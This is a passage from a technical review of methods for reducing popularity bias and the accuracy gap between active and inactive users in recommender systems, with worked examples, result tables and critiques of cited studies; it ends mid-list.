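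CPFair's main measure combines the user gap and the item gap into one score, and its value depends heavily on how the researchers calculate the user gap. For PF on Epinions, the 2022 paper reports a 34% improvement with both corrections, while *A Personalized Framework*, the extended version from 2024, reports 60%. The accuracy and exposure figures are identical in the two papers. The 2022 values for the user gap match the difference between the groups' accuracies divided by their sum, whereas the 2024 values are the difference alone. That difference is only 0.045, against an item gap of 0.656, so the 2024 score mostly reflects exposure. By the 2022 calculation, the user gap for PF widened slightly, from 0.432 to 0.437.

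### Promoting less popular items

Re-ranking can also target popularity without comparing groups of users. Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mobasher (2019), in *Managing Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems with Personalized Re-ranking*, adapt xQuAD, a method for making web search results more varied. Their version builds each list one item at a time, choosing the candidate *v* with the highest value of

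$$(1-\lambda)\,P(v\mid u)+\lambda\sum_{c}P(c\mid u)\,P(v\mid c)\prod_{i\in S}\bigl(1-P(i\mid c,S)\bigr)$$

$P(v\mid u)$ is the base model's estimate that user *u* wants item *v*. The sum covers two categories, popular and unpopular items, and $P(v\mid c)$ is 1 for the category that *v* belongs to. $P(c\mid u)$ is the category's share of the user's history. The final product reduces the bonus for categories already in the list *S*. In the "binary" variant, the bonus disappears once the list has one item from the category. In the "smooth" variant, it shrinks as the category fills more of the list.

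Suppose λ is 0.2 and the list already has a popular film but no unpopular one. The base model scores the next popular film 0.90 and the best unpopular one 0.82. If 40% of the films in the user's history are unpopular, the binary variant scores the unpopular film 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.736 and the popular one 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72, so it adds the unpopular film to the list. If only 10% of the films in the history are unpopular, the unpopular film scores 0.676, so the variant adds the popular one instead.

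The researchers cut 100 candidates per user to ten. On Epinions, re-ranking that lowered NDCG by 10% gave exposure to about 15% of the unpopular items, up from almost none. On MovieLens, lowering NDCG by only 0.2% gave at least as much exposure. They suggest that suitable unpopular items are harder to find in sparse data. These coverage figures call for some caution because the printed formula counts the unpopular items in the average list, not the distinct unpopular items across all lists.

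The method works less well for users with short histories because $P(c\mid u)$ is then a poor estimate. If 20% of the films a user enjoys are unpopular, a random record of five of them has a 33% chance of including no unpopular films. The estimated share is then zero, so unpopular films get no bonus for that user, however large λ is. With fifty films, the chance is about 1 in 70,000. A service could reduce the problem by blending the user's share with the average for all users, giving the average more weight when the record is short.

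Abdollahpouri and colleagues didn't test this case. They removed Epinions users with fewer than 20 ratings because people with longer records are more likely to have rated unpopular items. This reduced the number of users from 40,163 to 8,144. The MovieLens data also excludes anyone with fewer than 20 ratings.

### Matching each user's taste for popular items

Other methods try to match the popularity of the recommendations to that of the items in the user's history, which may mean raising or lowering it. This is called calibration. *Exploring the Effect of Context-Awareness and Popularity Calibration on Popularity Bias* (2025), a study of place recommendations, found that this kind of re-ranking reduced both popularity bias and accuracy on Foursquare, though accuracy didn't fall significantly for the users least interested in popular places. The re-ranked lists had roughly the right shares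 of very popular and moderately popular places but still too few of the least popular.

Calibration assumes that a user's past behavior is a good guide to what they want next. The survey *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) covers 53 papers, most of which tested their methods only on recorded data. It points out that most systems calibrate equally strongly for everyone, although some users may prefer popular or trending items to a list that matches their history.

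Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, vary the strength and direction of the popularity adjustment for each user. Their method, SPREE, changes the base model's internal calculations as it produces recommendations, so it needs neither retraining nor a separate re-ranking step. The base model, SASRec, is a neural network that predicts a user's next item from the sequence of their past items.

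To find how the network represents popularity, the researchers feed it 5,000 invented histories of very popular items and 5,000 of very unpopular ones. They subtract the average internal vector of the popular set from that of the unpopular set to get the direction from popular to unpopular. A linear regression then predicts from a user's internal vector how far the recommendations will be from the user's taste, and the adjustment moves the vector along the popularity direction in proportion to this prediction.

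SPREE measures mismatch as the share of a user's past items that are less popular than the median recommended item, minus 0.5, the share for a perfect match. Suppose a user's five past items have 10, 50, 200, 800 and 3,000 interactions, and the median recommended item has 1,000. Four of the five are less popular than that median, so the mismatch is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, and SPREE moves the recommendations towards less popular items. If the mismatch is negative, SPREE moves them towards more popular items.

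The table shows the change in calibration error for 100-item lists. Calibration error compares the two popularity distributions at several points. Schirmer and colleagues used the strongest setting that reduced NDCG by no more than 10%. The last column shows how much of the variation in users' mismatch the regression explained.

| Dataset | SPREE | Same adjustment for all users | Variation explained |
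|---|---|---|---|
| Foursquare (places) | −4% | +143% | 18% |
| MovieLens-1M | −16% | +106% | 43% |
| MovieLens-20M | −9% | −10% | 64% |

On RateBeer, a dataset of beer reviews, SPREE reduced the error by 9%, and the regression explained 22% of the variation. Moving every user towards unpopular items made the match much worse on two datasets, because the base model's recommendations were not too popular to begin with. On both MovieLens datasets and on RateBeer, the recommendations were on average slightly less popular than the items in users' histories. This differs from most earlier results on popularity bias, perhaps partly because longer lists reach further into the catalogue.

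It's unclear how well SPREE would work for inactive users. Users average 144 to 216 interactions across the four datasets, and the researchers dropped those with fewer than five. With five past items, the measured share can only be a multiple of 0.2, so it can never equal 0.5. Even if the recommendations matched the user's taste perfectly, chance alone would give the measured mismatch a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.04 for a user with 150 items. The regression could reduce this problem by learning from other users with similar internal vectors, but it explained little of the variation on Foursquare and RateBeer even with long histories. SPREE also adjusts only the middle of the distribution, so it can't give someone who likes both hits and obscure items a wider mix.

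### Harm inside the groups

Group targets can hide losses for the items they are meant to help. *Fairness for All* (Pellegrini, Faraco and Deldjoo, 2023) repeated the item-side part of CPFair with five base models on five datasets. As in CPFair, the re-ranker estimated relevance from the training data.

In one case, re-ranking the recommendations of MultiVAE, a neural recommender, on Amazon luxury beauty products cut the exposure gap between popular and unpopular items by about half, from 46.18 to 22.56, while NDCG fell by 7%. But a novelty score, which is higher when the recommended items have fewer interactions, fell from 0.76 to 0.43 within the unpopular group and from 0.72 to 0.16 within the popular group. Within each group, the re-ranked lists gave the least popular items less exposure than the base model had.

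Pellegrini and colleagues blame the fixed threshold between the groups. Any item in the bottom 80% counts equally towards the target, so the re-ranker can meet it with the highest-scoring ones. These tend to be the most popular items in the group, just below the threshold, and they displace the items with the fewest interactions.

Their remedy multiplies each item's base score by its novelty raised to a power γ, which helps less popular items rank higher within both groups. The table shows the MultiVAE results. The within-group score is the average of the two groups' novelty scores.

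| Version | Exposure gap | NDCG | Within-group novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 46.18 | 0.00934 | 0.74 |
| Item-side re-ranking | 22.56 | 0.00869 | 0.29 |
| With novelty, γ = 0.1 | 6.42 | 0.00931 | 0.42 |
| With novelty, γ = 0.33 | 1.10 | 0.00708 | 0.58 |
| With novelty, γ = 1 | 2.40 | 0.00545 | 0.88 |

The smallest setting improved on plain re-ranking on all three measures. Only the largest setting brought within-group novelty back above the base model's level, but it lowered NDCG by 42%. With BPR on Foursquare, the largest setting cut NDCG from 0.0071 to 0.0018. Pellegrini and colleagues call the loss of accuracy mild, but these figures don't support that. Novelty also measures only whether obscure items were recommended, not whether the users who received them wanted them.

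In the repeat study, Pellegrini and colleagues also had trouble running the original code. The CPFair researchers had published it as a notebook for Google Colab, which had since dropped support for the version of TensorFlow the notebook needed. Neural base models such as NeuMF no longer ran, so Pellegrini's team rebuilt the experiments with a different software library.

The same weakness probably affects constraints on user groups. When the gap is penalised, inactive users whose relevant item scores just below their tenth-ranked one get a corrected list first, because this lowers the total score least. Someone whose relevant item is far down the candidate list gets no correction, even though the group's average improves. In the three-user example with ε at 0.5, the integer programme corrects B's list, but C, the worse-served of the two inactive users, still has a miss.

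*A Personalized Framework* plots the distribution of accuracy across individual users and concludes from the plot that all three corrections lowered accuracy for both active and inactive users, and that the user-only correction lowered it most. This contradicts the paper's own tables for Epinions and Last.fm, where the user-only correction raised inactive users' average NDCG with all four base models.

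## Changing the training to serve inactive users

Changing the training alters the scores that decide which items become candidates, so it can recover items that the base model left out, which re-ranking can't do.

*In-processing User Constrained Dominant Sets for User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems* attributes the gap between active and inactive users to the training itself. The researchers trained NeuMF on Gowalla and found that active users produced larger gradients, so their data moved the model's parameters more. Re-ranking leaves that imbalance in place. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Exploration and Optimization for Digital Service Networks*, report that the most active 5% of Epinions users produced 17.2% of the gradients in one pass over the data. But these users also have about 17% of the interactions, so the figure mostly reflects their longer records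 and doesn't show that their data move the model away from inactive users' preferences.

The available methods either change how much each user's data counts or borrow information from other users.

### Weighting and resampling

The oldest remedies edit the training data. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026) describes resampling the records to change the proportions of user groups, and adding "antidote data", such as ratings from invented users, to counteract the unfairness in the real records. Wen, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally-robust Recommendations for Improving Worst-case User Experience*, warn that resampling is sensitive to outliers and that repeating a small group's records can cause overfitting. For example, copying a user's five purchases ten times adds no new information about that user, and it gives a purchase made as a gift ten times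 the weight.

Weights in the loss do the same job without copying anything. As described earlier, giving every user equal weight had mixed results, and gentler weights helped the least active users a little. Liu and colleagues, who compared equal weights with weights by activity, used the comparison to build a method called PAIR:

$$L=-\sum_{u} d_u^{\alpha}\;\mathbb{E}_{i,j}\left[d_i^{-\beta}\,\ln\sigma(\hat{x}_{ui}-\hat{x}_{uj})\right]$$

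Here $d_u$ is the number of items the user has chosen, and $d_i$ is the number of users who have chosen item *i*. The expectation averages over randomly drawn pairs of a chosen item *i* and an unseen item *j*. With α = 0 every user has the same weight, and with α = 1 more active users have more weight, as in the original BPR loss. A β above 0 gives more weight to choices of unpopular items.

The invented example below shows how four users would share the total weight if α and β were both 0.5.

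| User | Items chosen | Users per item | Equal weights | Original BPR | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, unpopular tastes | 100 | 25 | 25% | 48% | 67% |
| Heavy, popular tastes | 100 | 400 | 25% | 48% | 17% |
| Light, unpopular tastes | 4 | 25 | 25% | 2% | 13% |
| Light, popular tastes | 4 | 400 | 25% | 2% | 3% |

PAIR gives more weight to heavy users with unpopular tastes, because their data had helped other users most in the earlier experiments. Liu and colleagues report that the tuned settings gave light users less weight than equal weighting would. Light users can still have more weight than under the original BPR loss, as in the example.

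Unlike most methods in this field, PAIR therefore aims to help the half of users whose items are less popular than the median user's. About half of these users are heavy users, and the group is not always badly served. With LightGCN and equal weights, the group's recall on Gowalla was 0.2006, against 0.1805 for all users.

The next table gives recall in the top 20. "Item weights only" means PAIR with α fixed at 0. The last column covers users with unpopular tastes.

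| Model and data | Equal weights | Item weights only | PAIR | Unpopular tastes, equal weights → PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation, Gowalla | 0.0976 | 0.1203 | 0.1203 | 0.1201 → 0.1401 |
| Matrix factorisation, Yelp | 0.0276 | 0.0350 | 0.0344 | 0.0273 → 0.0347 |
| Matrix factorisation, Amazon books | 0.0039 | 0.0040 | 0.0043 | 0.0022 → 0.0028 |
| LightGCN, Gowalla | 0.1805 | 0.1804 | 0.1797 | 0.2006 → 0.2005 |
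| LightGCN, Yelp | 0.0620 | 0.0630 | 0.0641 | 0.0628 → 0.0655 |
| LightGCN, Amazon books | 0.0349 | 0.0351 | 0.0352 | 0.0315 → 0.0316 |

PAIR improved matrix factorisation a lot and LightGCN very little. Most of the improvement came from the item weights. For matrix factorisation on Gowalla, PAIR's scores exactly match those from using the item weights alone, so the tuning must have set α to 0, so that user activity had no effect.

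The activity weights did more to reduce popularity bias. Liu and colleagues measured the correlation between an item's popularity and how highly the model ranks it for the users who chose it. For LightGCN on Amazon books, the correlation fell from 0.417 with equal weights to 0.404 with item weights and 0.378 with PAIR.

Liu and colleagues don't report separate results for light users, so PAIR may have helped or hurt them. The paper's one re-ranking baseline gives unpopular items a bonus and puts no constraint on user groups. It lowered recall by 10.2% on average.

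### Training for the worst-served group

Fixed weights require the service to decide in advance who needs help. Distributionally robust optimisation, or DRO, lets the losses decide. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples. The version for groups of users minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{g} w_g\,L_g(\theta),\qquad w_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g w_g=1$$

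θ stands for the model's parameters and $L_g$ for the average loss in group *g*. The inner maximum would put all the weight on the group with the highest loss. In practice the algorithm moves the weights gradually. After each batch of examples it multiplies $w_g$ by $e^{\eta L_g}$, rescales the weights so that they sum to 1, and then updates the model with the weighted loss.

If two groups start with equal weights and have steady losses of 2 and 3, a step size of η = 0.1 raises the second group's weight to 0.73 after ten batches and 0.95 after thirty. Wen and colleagues found that a step size of 0.1 was too large, because the worst-performing group dominated training and the others didn't learn enough.

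Small groups cause another difficulty because a batch may contain few of their members, which makes the measured loss and the weights based on it fluctuate. Wen and colleagues' method, Streaming-DRO (S-DRO), instead uses a running average of the loss, which moves a tenth of the way towards each new measurement. If the average is 3 and an unusual batch gives a loss of 8, the average rises only to 3.5.

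They first simulated ten rounds of recommendation and retraining on MovieLens-1M. With ordinary training, the relevance of recommendations for users with unpopular tastes fell from 0.3 to 0.09, while the average over all users stayed level. DRO kept the worst group's relevance steady. The simulation exaggerates the problem because its niche users are programmed to like unpopular films, so their recommendations become less relevant whenever a recommender drifts towards popular films.

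The main tests used MovieLens-20M and Amazon book reviews, with recall in the top 100 measured against the full catalogue.

| Data and users' tastes | Share of users | Ordinary training | Weights by group size | Group DRO | S-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, popular | 54% | 0.457 | 0.460 | 0.443 | 0.451 |
| MovieLens, mixed | 29% | 0.261 | 0.260 | 0.282 | 0.288 |
| MovieLens, unpopular | 17% | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.218 | 0.222 |
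| Amazon, popular | 52% | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.132 | 0.139 |
| Amazon, mixed | 35% | 0.123 | 0.124 | 0.151 | 0.152 |
| Amazon, unpopular | 13% | 0.153 | 0.194 | 0.160 | 0.161 |

S-DRO raised the worst group's recall by 15% on MovieLens and 13% on Amazon, and average recall over all users also rose. Weighting by group size failed on Amazon because the smallest group was already the best served. The weights raised its recall further and lowered the largest group's.

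These groups are based on taste, and on MovieLens the worst-served group, users with unpopular tastes, is highly active. They make up 17% of users but supply 35% of the ratings, and they average between three and four times as many ratings as users with popular tastes. The result shows that worst-group training can help users who have plenty of data but whose tastes the majority outweighs, though it provides little evidence about users with hardly any data.

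In *Improving Minimax Group Fairness in Sequential Recommendation*, Acharya, Wardrope and colleagues (2025) grouped users by history length as well as by taste. Using the sequence model SASRec as their base, they compared group DRO and S-DRO with a third variant, conditional value at risk (CVaR), which needs no groups. In each batch, CVaR trains only on a set fraction of users, those with the highest losses. If the fraction is a fifth and the batch has 1,000 users, the 200 worst-served users determine the update.

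On data from the online retailer Retailrocket and on MovieLens-1M, all three variants gave better NDCG than ordinary training, both within groups and overall, and CVaR did best. Group DRO and S-DRO were sensitive to the choice of grouping. A user can have both a short history and unpopular tastes, but the two methods can group users by only one of these traits at a time.

This doesn't fit well with Wen and colleagues' reason for using groups, which was that training on the worst individual cases puts too much weight on outliers. A user may have a high loss because training gives them too little weight or because their purchases are unpredictable, and CVaR doesn't distinguish between the two. SASRec may suit CVaR better than matrix factorisation does, because it has no separate vector for each user. Extra weight on users with short histories improves the network that processes every user's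 history, whereas in matrix factorisation much of that weight goes into fitting those users' own vectors to their few choices.

### A separate weight for every user

Han and colleagues' 2025 method, IR-UOF, also works from individual losses, but spreads the weight over more users. Within each activity group, it looks for the weights $b_i$ that solve

$$\max_b\ \sum_i b_i\,l_i-\alpha\sum_i b_i^2,\qquad \sum_i b_i=K_g,\quad b_i\ge 0$$

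where $l_i$ is user *i*'s loss and $K_g$ is the group's total weight. Without the squared term, the worst-served user would get everything. With it, the solution is $b_i=\max(0,\,(l_i-\nu)/2\alpha)$, where ν is the threshold at which the weights add up to $K_g$.

Suppose four users have losses of 5, 4, 2 and 1 and share a total weight of 2. With α = 1, the threshold is 2.5 and the weights are 1.25, 0.75, 0 and 0. With α = 3, the threshold is 0 and the weights are 0.83, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.17. As α grows further, the weights approach 0.5 each, as in ordinary training.

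The method divides the total weight between active and inactive users in proportion to each group's summed loss. A group whose average loss is 20% higher therefore gets 20% more weight per user, which is a mild correction. To avoid sudden changes, each round of training moves the weights only part of the way to their new values, and these steps shrink to zero by the last round.

Han and colleagues' example loss is a sum over items, so it grows with the length of a user's record. Unless the code averages it, a user with a hundred purchases could have a higher loss than a user with five, even if the model fits the first user better. IR-UOF would then give more weight to active users.

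### Matching inactive users to active ones

If the trouble is scarcity, more weight on the same few records won't help much, and the model needs information from somewhere else. In-UCDS, the method in the 2023 paper on dominant sets, takes it from active users with similar records. It finds the matches once, before training:

1. For each inactive user, build a network containing that user and all the active users. The strength of a link is the number of items that two users have in common.
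2. Find a tight cluster in this network that includes the inactive user.
3. Keep the three active users who belong to the cluster most strongly.

The cluster comes from a technique called constrained dominant sets. Let *H* be the table of links and $x_i$ the strength of user *i*'s membership. The method solves

$$\max_x\ x^{\top}(H-c\,J)\,x,\qquad \sum_i x_i=1,\quad x_i\ge 0$$

*J* has a 1 on the diagonal for each active user and a 0 for the inactive one. Subtracting *c* penalises only the active users' membership in the cluster, and a large enough *c* guarantees that the inactive user stays in it.

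During training, In-UCDS adds a penalty to the base model's loss. The penalty is the squared distance between an inactive user's vector and the average vector of the user's three matches, averaged over all inactive users and multiplied by a small constant. This pulls the inactive user's vector and the matches' vectors towards each other, and the researchers credit this two-way pull for some of the gains that active users made.

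The constant is 0.00001. Gowalla has about 32,000 inactive users, so the printed formula gives each user's distance a weight of about 3 in 10 billion. It's hard to see how a weight that small could produce the gains reported below, so the code may scale the penalty differently.

### The pull towards majority taste

Making an inactive user's vector more like those of active users is risky when the inactive user has unusual tastes. For example, a user might have watched four obscure silent films and one blockbuster. Few active users have seen the silent films, but hundreds have seen the blockbuster, and In-UCDS counts every shared film equally. The active users it selects may therefore share only the blockbuster with this user, and the penalty pulls the user's vector towards theirs.

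The clustering step can add to this. Suppose an inactive user shares two films with each of three active users. The first two active users share 40 films with each other, and the third shares only one film with each of them. With *c* at 41, just above the minimum of 40.05, the solution gives the first two a membership of 0.22 each and the third only 0.02. The third active user is just as similar to the inactive user, but gets a lower membership because they share so few films with the other two. Heavy viewers of popular films have many films in common, so a rule of this kind tends to favour them.

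The researchers argue instead that clustering finds matches who reflect what is distinctive about a user. As evidence, they compare In-UCDS with a version that picks the active users with the most shared items. With NeuMF, clustering raised NDCG@10 from 0.3783 to 0.4017 on Epinions, from 0.4799 to 0.5043 on MovieLens and from 0.3932 to 0.3984 on Gowalla. However, these are averages over all users, and the paper doesn't split them by taste. Most users like popular items, so a pull towards the majority could raise the averages while harming users with less common tastes.

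Accuracy and fairness both got worse when the researchers used many more than three matches. They attribute this to a large cluster blurring the user's own characteristics. Giving shared obscure items more weight than shared blockbusters might reduce the blurring.

Short records also make the matches unreliable. An inactive user with five items may share one or two of them with hundreds of active users, and a single new purchase can change which of them is the closest match. Han and colleagues make this criticism in the IR-UOF paper. As they removed more of the interactions from each dataset, IR-UOF's lead over the methods that match users widened.

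### Tests beside constrained re-ranking

The In-UCDS experiments include the re-ranker of Li and colleagues and a version of S-DRO with activity groups. The researchers hide one item per user and rank it against 99 unseen ones. They chose this design because holding out a tenth of the interactions gives active users more hidden items, which they argue artificially widens the gap between active and inactive users.

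Their results support that argument. Before any correction, active users' F1@10 was only 1.02 to 1.19 times that of inactive users across four base models and three datasets, whereas Li and colleagues found ratios of 2.2 to 3.1. Differences between the datasets may explain part of the change, but a smaller gap is also what one would expect if much of the original F1 gap came from arithmetic.

The table shows NDCG@10 for NeuMF, with active users first and inactive users second.

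| Method | Epinions | MovieLens | Gowalla |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.3800 / 0.3596 | 0.5352 / 0.4412 | 0.4717 / 0.3897 |
| Constrained re-ranking | 0.3729 / 0.3600 | 0.5068 / 0.4412 | 0.4610 / 0.3899 |
| S-DRO | 0.3681 / 0.3594 | 0.5155 / 0.4486 | 0.4529 / 0.3901 |
| In-UCDS | 0.4093 / 0.4013 | 0.5385 / 0.5025 | 0.4288 / 0.3968 |

Re-ranking narrowed the gap by lowering active users' scores and barely helped inactive users. S-DRO had a similar effect. It lowered active users' NDCG in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and changed inactive users' NDCG by less than 0.01 in 11 of them. The exception was VAECF on Gowalla, where the printed group scores don't match the printed overall score. If active users' dominance were the main problem, the extra weight S-DRO puts on inactive users should have helped them more.

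In-UCDS raised NDCG for inactive users in all 12 combinations, while active users gained in five and lost in seven. Judging by these figures, borrowing from other users helped inactive users far more than changing their weights did.

The comparison with re-ranking is uneven because the researchers tuned In-UCDS but ran the re-ranker's original code with default settings. They also don't say whether the re-ranker used relevance labels. The results suggest that it didn't use the correct labels. Inactive users' F1@10 fell in nine of the 12 combinations, and a solver that knew the hidden items would have no reason to remove them from inactive users' lists, since that would lower the total score and widen the gap. The re-ranked gaps cluster near round numbers, which suggested label use in the original study. This is weaker evidence here because In-UCDS's gaps also cluster near round numbers, although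 In-UCDS has no target to meet.

The re-ranked F1 scores for VAECF and NeuMF on Epinions are also identical to four decimal places for every group, which looks like a copying error.

The experiment doesn't test the argument about candidates either, because each user has only 100 items to rank and the hidden item is always available to the re-ranker. A fair test would have the base model rank the full catalogue and give the re-ranker only the top 100.

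The base models may also be poorly tuned. All of them trained for 200 passes at the same learning rate, with other settings taken from their original papers. Pulling users' vectors together discourages a model from fitting noise, so better tuning of the base models might have produced some of the same gain. That would explain why active users sometimes improved too.

In-UCDS is also the comparison method in the March 2025 companion paper by Liu and colleagues, so that paper isn't an independent test of it.

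Han and colleagues tested IR-UOF on the same three datasets, with the same kind of hidden-item test, against the re-ranker, S-DRO, In-UCDS and two newer matching methods. They report that IR-UOF was the most accurate and the fairest in every case, and that it improved fairness by at least 3.8%. They again ran the re-ranker from its authors' code with default settings and don't mention relevance labels. Applying IR-UOF's weights only to inactive users worked much better than applying them only to active users, and applying them to both groups worked best.

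### Optimal transport and hypergraphs

The two newer matching methods, both from 2024, try to share information more widely than In-UCDS does. II-GOOT, an optimal transport method by Han and colleagues, has one stage within groups, meant to make up for inactive users' sparse data, and one between groups, meant to narrow the training gap.

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. In its standard form, $C_{ij}$ is the cost of matching user *i* to user *j*, and $T_{ij}$ is how much of the match to make:

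$$\min_T\ \sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,C_{ij},\qquad \sum_j T_{ij}=a_i,\quad \sum_i T_{ij}=b_j,\quad T_{ij}\ge 0$$

The conditions fix how much each user gives and receives, unlike a nearest-neighbour rule. Suppose inactive user 1 is at distance 1 from active user A and 2 from B, and inactive user 2 is at distance 1 from A and 4 from B. Nearest-neighbour matching sends both to A. If A and B must each take one, the plan with the smallest total distance sends user 2 to A and user 1 to B, for a total of 3. The opposite assignment totals 5. Spreading the matches stops a few typical active users from becoming the model for everyone, but it can also match an unusual user to someone quite different, because every user must be matched.

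The same paper proposed the metric mentioned earlier for exposing models that serve both groups badly. The IR-UOF paper a year later, with the same lead author, went back to UGF. In it, Han and colleagues write that such alternatives mostly repeat what accuracy scores like NDCG already show and don't address fairness specifically.

The other method, HyperUOF, uses a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join any number of users. All the buyers of a product can share a single link, for example, so the model can use relations among many active and inactive users at once. In a common design, the model gives each link the average of its members' vectors, then gives each user the average of their links' vectors. An inactive user with five purchases therefore gets information from everyone who bought any of those five products.

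This design also risks pulling users towards the majority. The link for a bestseller with 5,000 buyers averages a large part of the customer base, so its vector is close to that of the typical customer, whereas the link for an obscure item might average only ten people, who have something specific in common. A user whose five purchases are all bestsellers therefore gets almost no personal information from the links. Giving less weight to large links would help, as long as the user has some small ones.

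### Choosing the unseen items for each group

Pairwise training also needs items the user hasn't chosen, and a service can select these differently for active and inactive users. The 2023 study of negative sampling described earlier suggests using many comparisons for active users and few for inactive users.

Some recent designs instead estimate the accuracy gap during training and, in proportion to it, give the worse-served group more informative unseen items, usually ones that the model scores highly. These items teach the model more per comparison because the BPR loss scales each update by 1 − σ(*z*), where *z* is the chosen item's score minus the unseen item's. This factor is 0.05 for an unseen item that trails by 3 and 0.38, about eight times as much, for one that trails by 0.5.

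Users are most likely to want the popular items among those they have not seen. Ranking these items lower could remove the recommendations that would have helped an inactive user. Whether this harm outweighs the benefit probably depends on the size of the catalogue, since in a small one even inactive users have seen most of the popular items.

Language models can also lengthen short records by writing extra training data, but the two systems of this kind mentioned earlier increased popularity bias.

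### What retraining costs

Most of these methods add little time to each pass over the data. PAIR redistributes a fixed number of triples among users, so the amount of work stays the same. S-DRO stores one weight and one running average per group. CVaR finds the highest losses in each batch. IR-UOF sorts all users by loss in every round, which for Gowalla's 33,699 users means roughly half a million comparisons. Han and colleagues call this overhead slight in their timing experiment but relatively high in their conclusion, where they suggest recalculating the weights less often.

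In-UCDS took the longest to train of the methods in its own timing test because of its clustering step. The researchers point out that the cost of this step depends only on the size of the dataset, so it matters less when the base model is slow to train. But the cost grows quickly with the number of users. Gowalla has about 1,685 active users, so each inactive user's network has about 2.8 million entries, and one round of updates for all inactive users takes about 91 billion multiplications if the program uses every entry. With ten million users, 500,000 of them active, a round would take more than 10¹⁸ multiplications. A large service would have to restrict each network to the active users who share at least one item with the inactive user, and probably to a sample of those.

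Tuning takes more computation than any of this. Testing a new setting for a re-ranker takes seconds because the base model's scores don't change, but each new setting for a training method requires another full training run. Testing every combination of five values each for PAIR's α and β therefore takes 25 runs. Wen and colleagues had to tune the step size separately for each dataset. A service that retrains every night can use a chosen setting in its normal training runs with almost no extra computation, but it has to search again if it later wants a smaller accuracy gap.

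## Whether inactive users should receive equal accuracy

Most methods for helping inactive users treat a smaller accuracy gap as an improvement in itself. The survey *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022) finds that research in this field often doesn't examine such moral claims closely enough.

### Reasons for narrowing the gap

Fu and colleagues point out that inactive users are the majority. This is true by definition under the 5% rule, but purchase counts also show it. In their Amazon clothing data, about 28,900 of 39,000 customers (74%) had only four or five purchases in the training set, and 36 had thirty or more. A recommender that works well only for people with long records therefore serves very few customers. Fu and colleagues also see a commercial case, since better recommendations might persuade the other customers to buy more.

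Inactivity isn't always a choice. People with low incomes and limited credit often buy less, so a recommender that serves heavy buyers best may serve poorer customers worst. Fu and colleagues don't measure this, because users often prefer not to disclose their finances, while activity is easy to observe.

A rough calculation suggests that the accuracy gap between income groups could be much smaller than the gap between active and inactive users. Suppose 5% of customers are active, and low-income customers are 40% of all customers but only 10% of the active group. Then 1.25% of low-income customers are active, compared with 7.5% of the others. If the NDCG gap between active and inactive users is 32 points, as Li and colleagues found for NeuMF on groceries, the gap between the income groups is only 2 points. It would be larger if accuracy also rises with activity inside the inactive group,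 as it probably does. Still, narrowing the activity gap is an indirect way to help poorer customers.

Fu and colleagues don't aim for complete parity, because they accept that users with different records also differ in their preferences.

### When badly served users leave

Users who get poor recommendations may leave, which reduces the data about people like them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this process for any service that retrains on its users' data. The expected number of users from group *k* in the next round is

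$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k$$

where $R_k$ is the group's average loss under the current model, ν is the share of users who stay at that loss, and $b_k$ is the number of newcomers. The service then retrains on whoever is present, minimising the average loss.

In the simplest example, one group of users wants the value −1 and the other wants 1. The model outputs a single number θ for everybody, and a user's loss is the squared distance between θ and the value they want. The share of each group that stays is $e^{-\text{loss}}$. If the groups are equally large, θ = 0 minimizes the average loss, every user has a loss of 1, and 37% of each group stays.

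This balance is unstable. If one group becomes slightly larger, θ moves towards it, so more of its members stay and more of the other group leave. According to the formula, the larger group's lead grows by about 10% per round at first. Eventually θ almost reaches the larger group's value, and about 98% of the smaller group leave each round, so nearly everyone in it is a newcomer.

The main result generalises this. Suppose *K* groups start with equal sizes and equal losses. Training on the average loss still drives them apart if

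$$\rho_{\max}\!\left(\nabla L\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L^{\top}\right) > \frac{1-\nu}{-\nu'/K}$$

Here ∇*L* holds the groups' gradients, *H* is the curvature of the average loss, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. The left side is large when a small change in the mix of users greatly changes some group's loss. The right side is small when users are likely to stay at the current loss but sensitive to changes in it. In the example, the left side is 4 and the right side is about 3.4.

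Hashimoto and colleagues' remedy is a form of the worst-case training described in the previous section, and it needs no group labels. It ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and squares the excess for the rest. With a threshold of 1, losses of 0.8, 1.5 and 3 count as 0, 0.25 and 4. In a simulated classification task, almost all the users in one group had left after 500 rounds of ordinary training, although the groups had started equal. Worst-case training kept the smaller group's accuracy at about 0.8.

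They also prove that a group's share of users stays above a chosen minimum if its loss stays low enough. For example, suppose a group makes up 30% of newcomers and no group keeps more than 90% of its users each round. If the group starts above a 20% share and keeps at least 85% of its users each round, its share can't fall below 20%.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested worst-case training on people by building autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. A thousand paid participants copied out tweets with the systems' help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5, and said whether they would keep using the system. The researchers then fed these answers into the model of users staying and leaving. With worst-case training, median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets rose from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.70 to 0.85, while both fell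 slightly for the Standard American English tweets. But people's statements that they would continue are weaker evidence than records of who came back, and the participants didn't necessarily speak the dialect they were typing.

The model fits inactive users imperfectly. Its groups are permanent and the group at risk is small, whereas inactive users may become active if they stay, and they are 95% of all users under the usual rule. The model fits users with unusual tastes better. The more direct danger for inactive users is that they leave before their records are long enough to produce good recommendations. The model doesn't cover this, because a user's loss doesn't depend on the length of that user's record.

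### Accuracy in return for data

Zhang, Fang and Sun argue that accuracy should rise with a user's contribution to training. Everyone's recommendations depend on the data that active users supply. Active users may have less reason to keep supplying it if a service makes their recommendations worse to match those of other users.

Their contribution score is the average of three measures, each rescaled to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across users:

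- the number of interactions in the user's record
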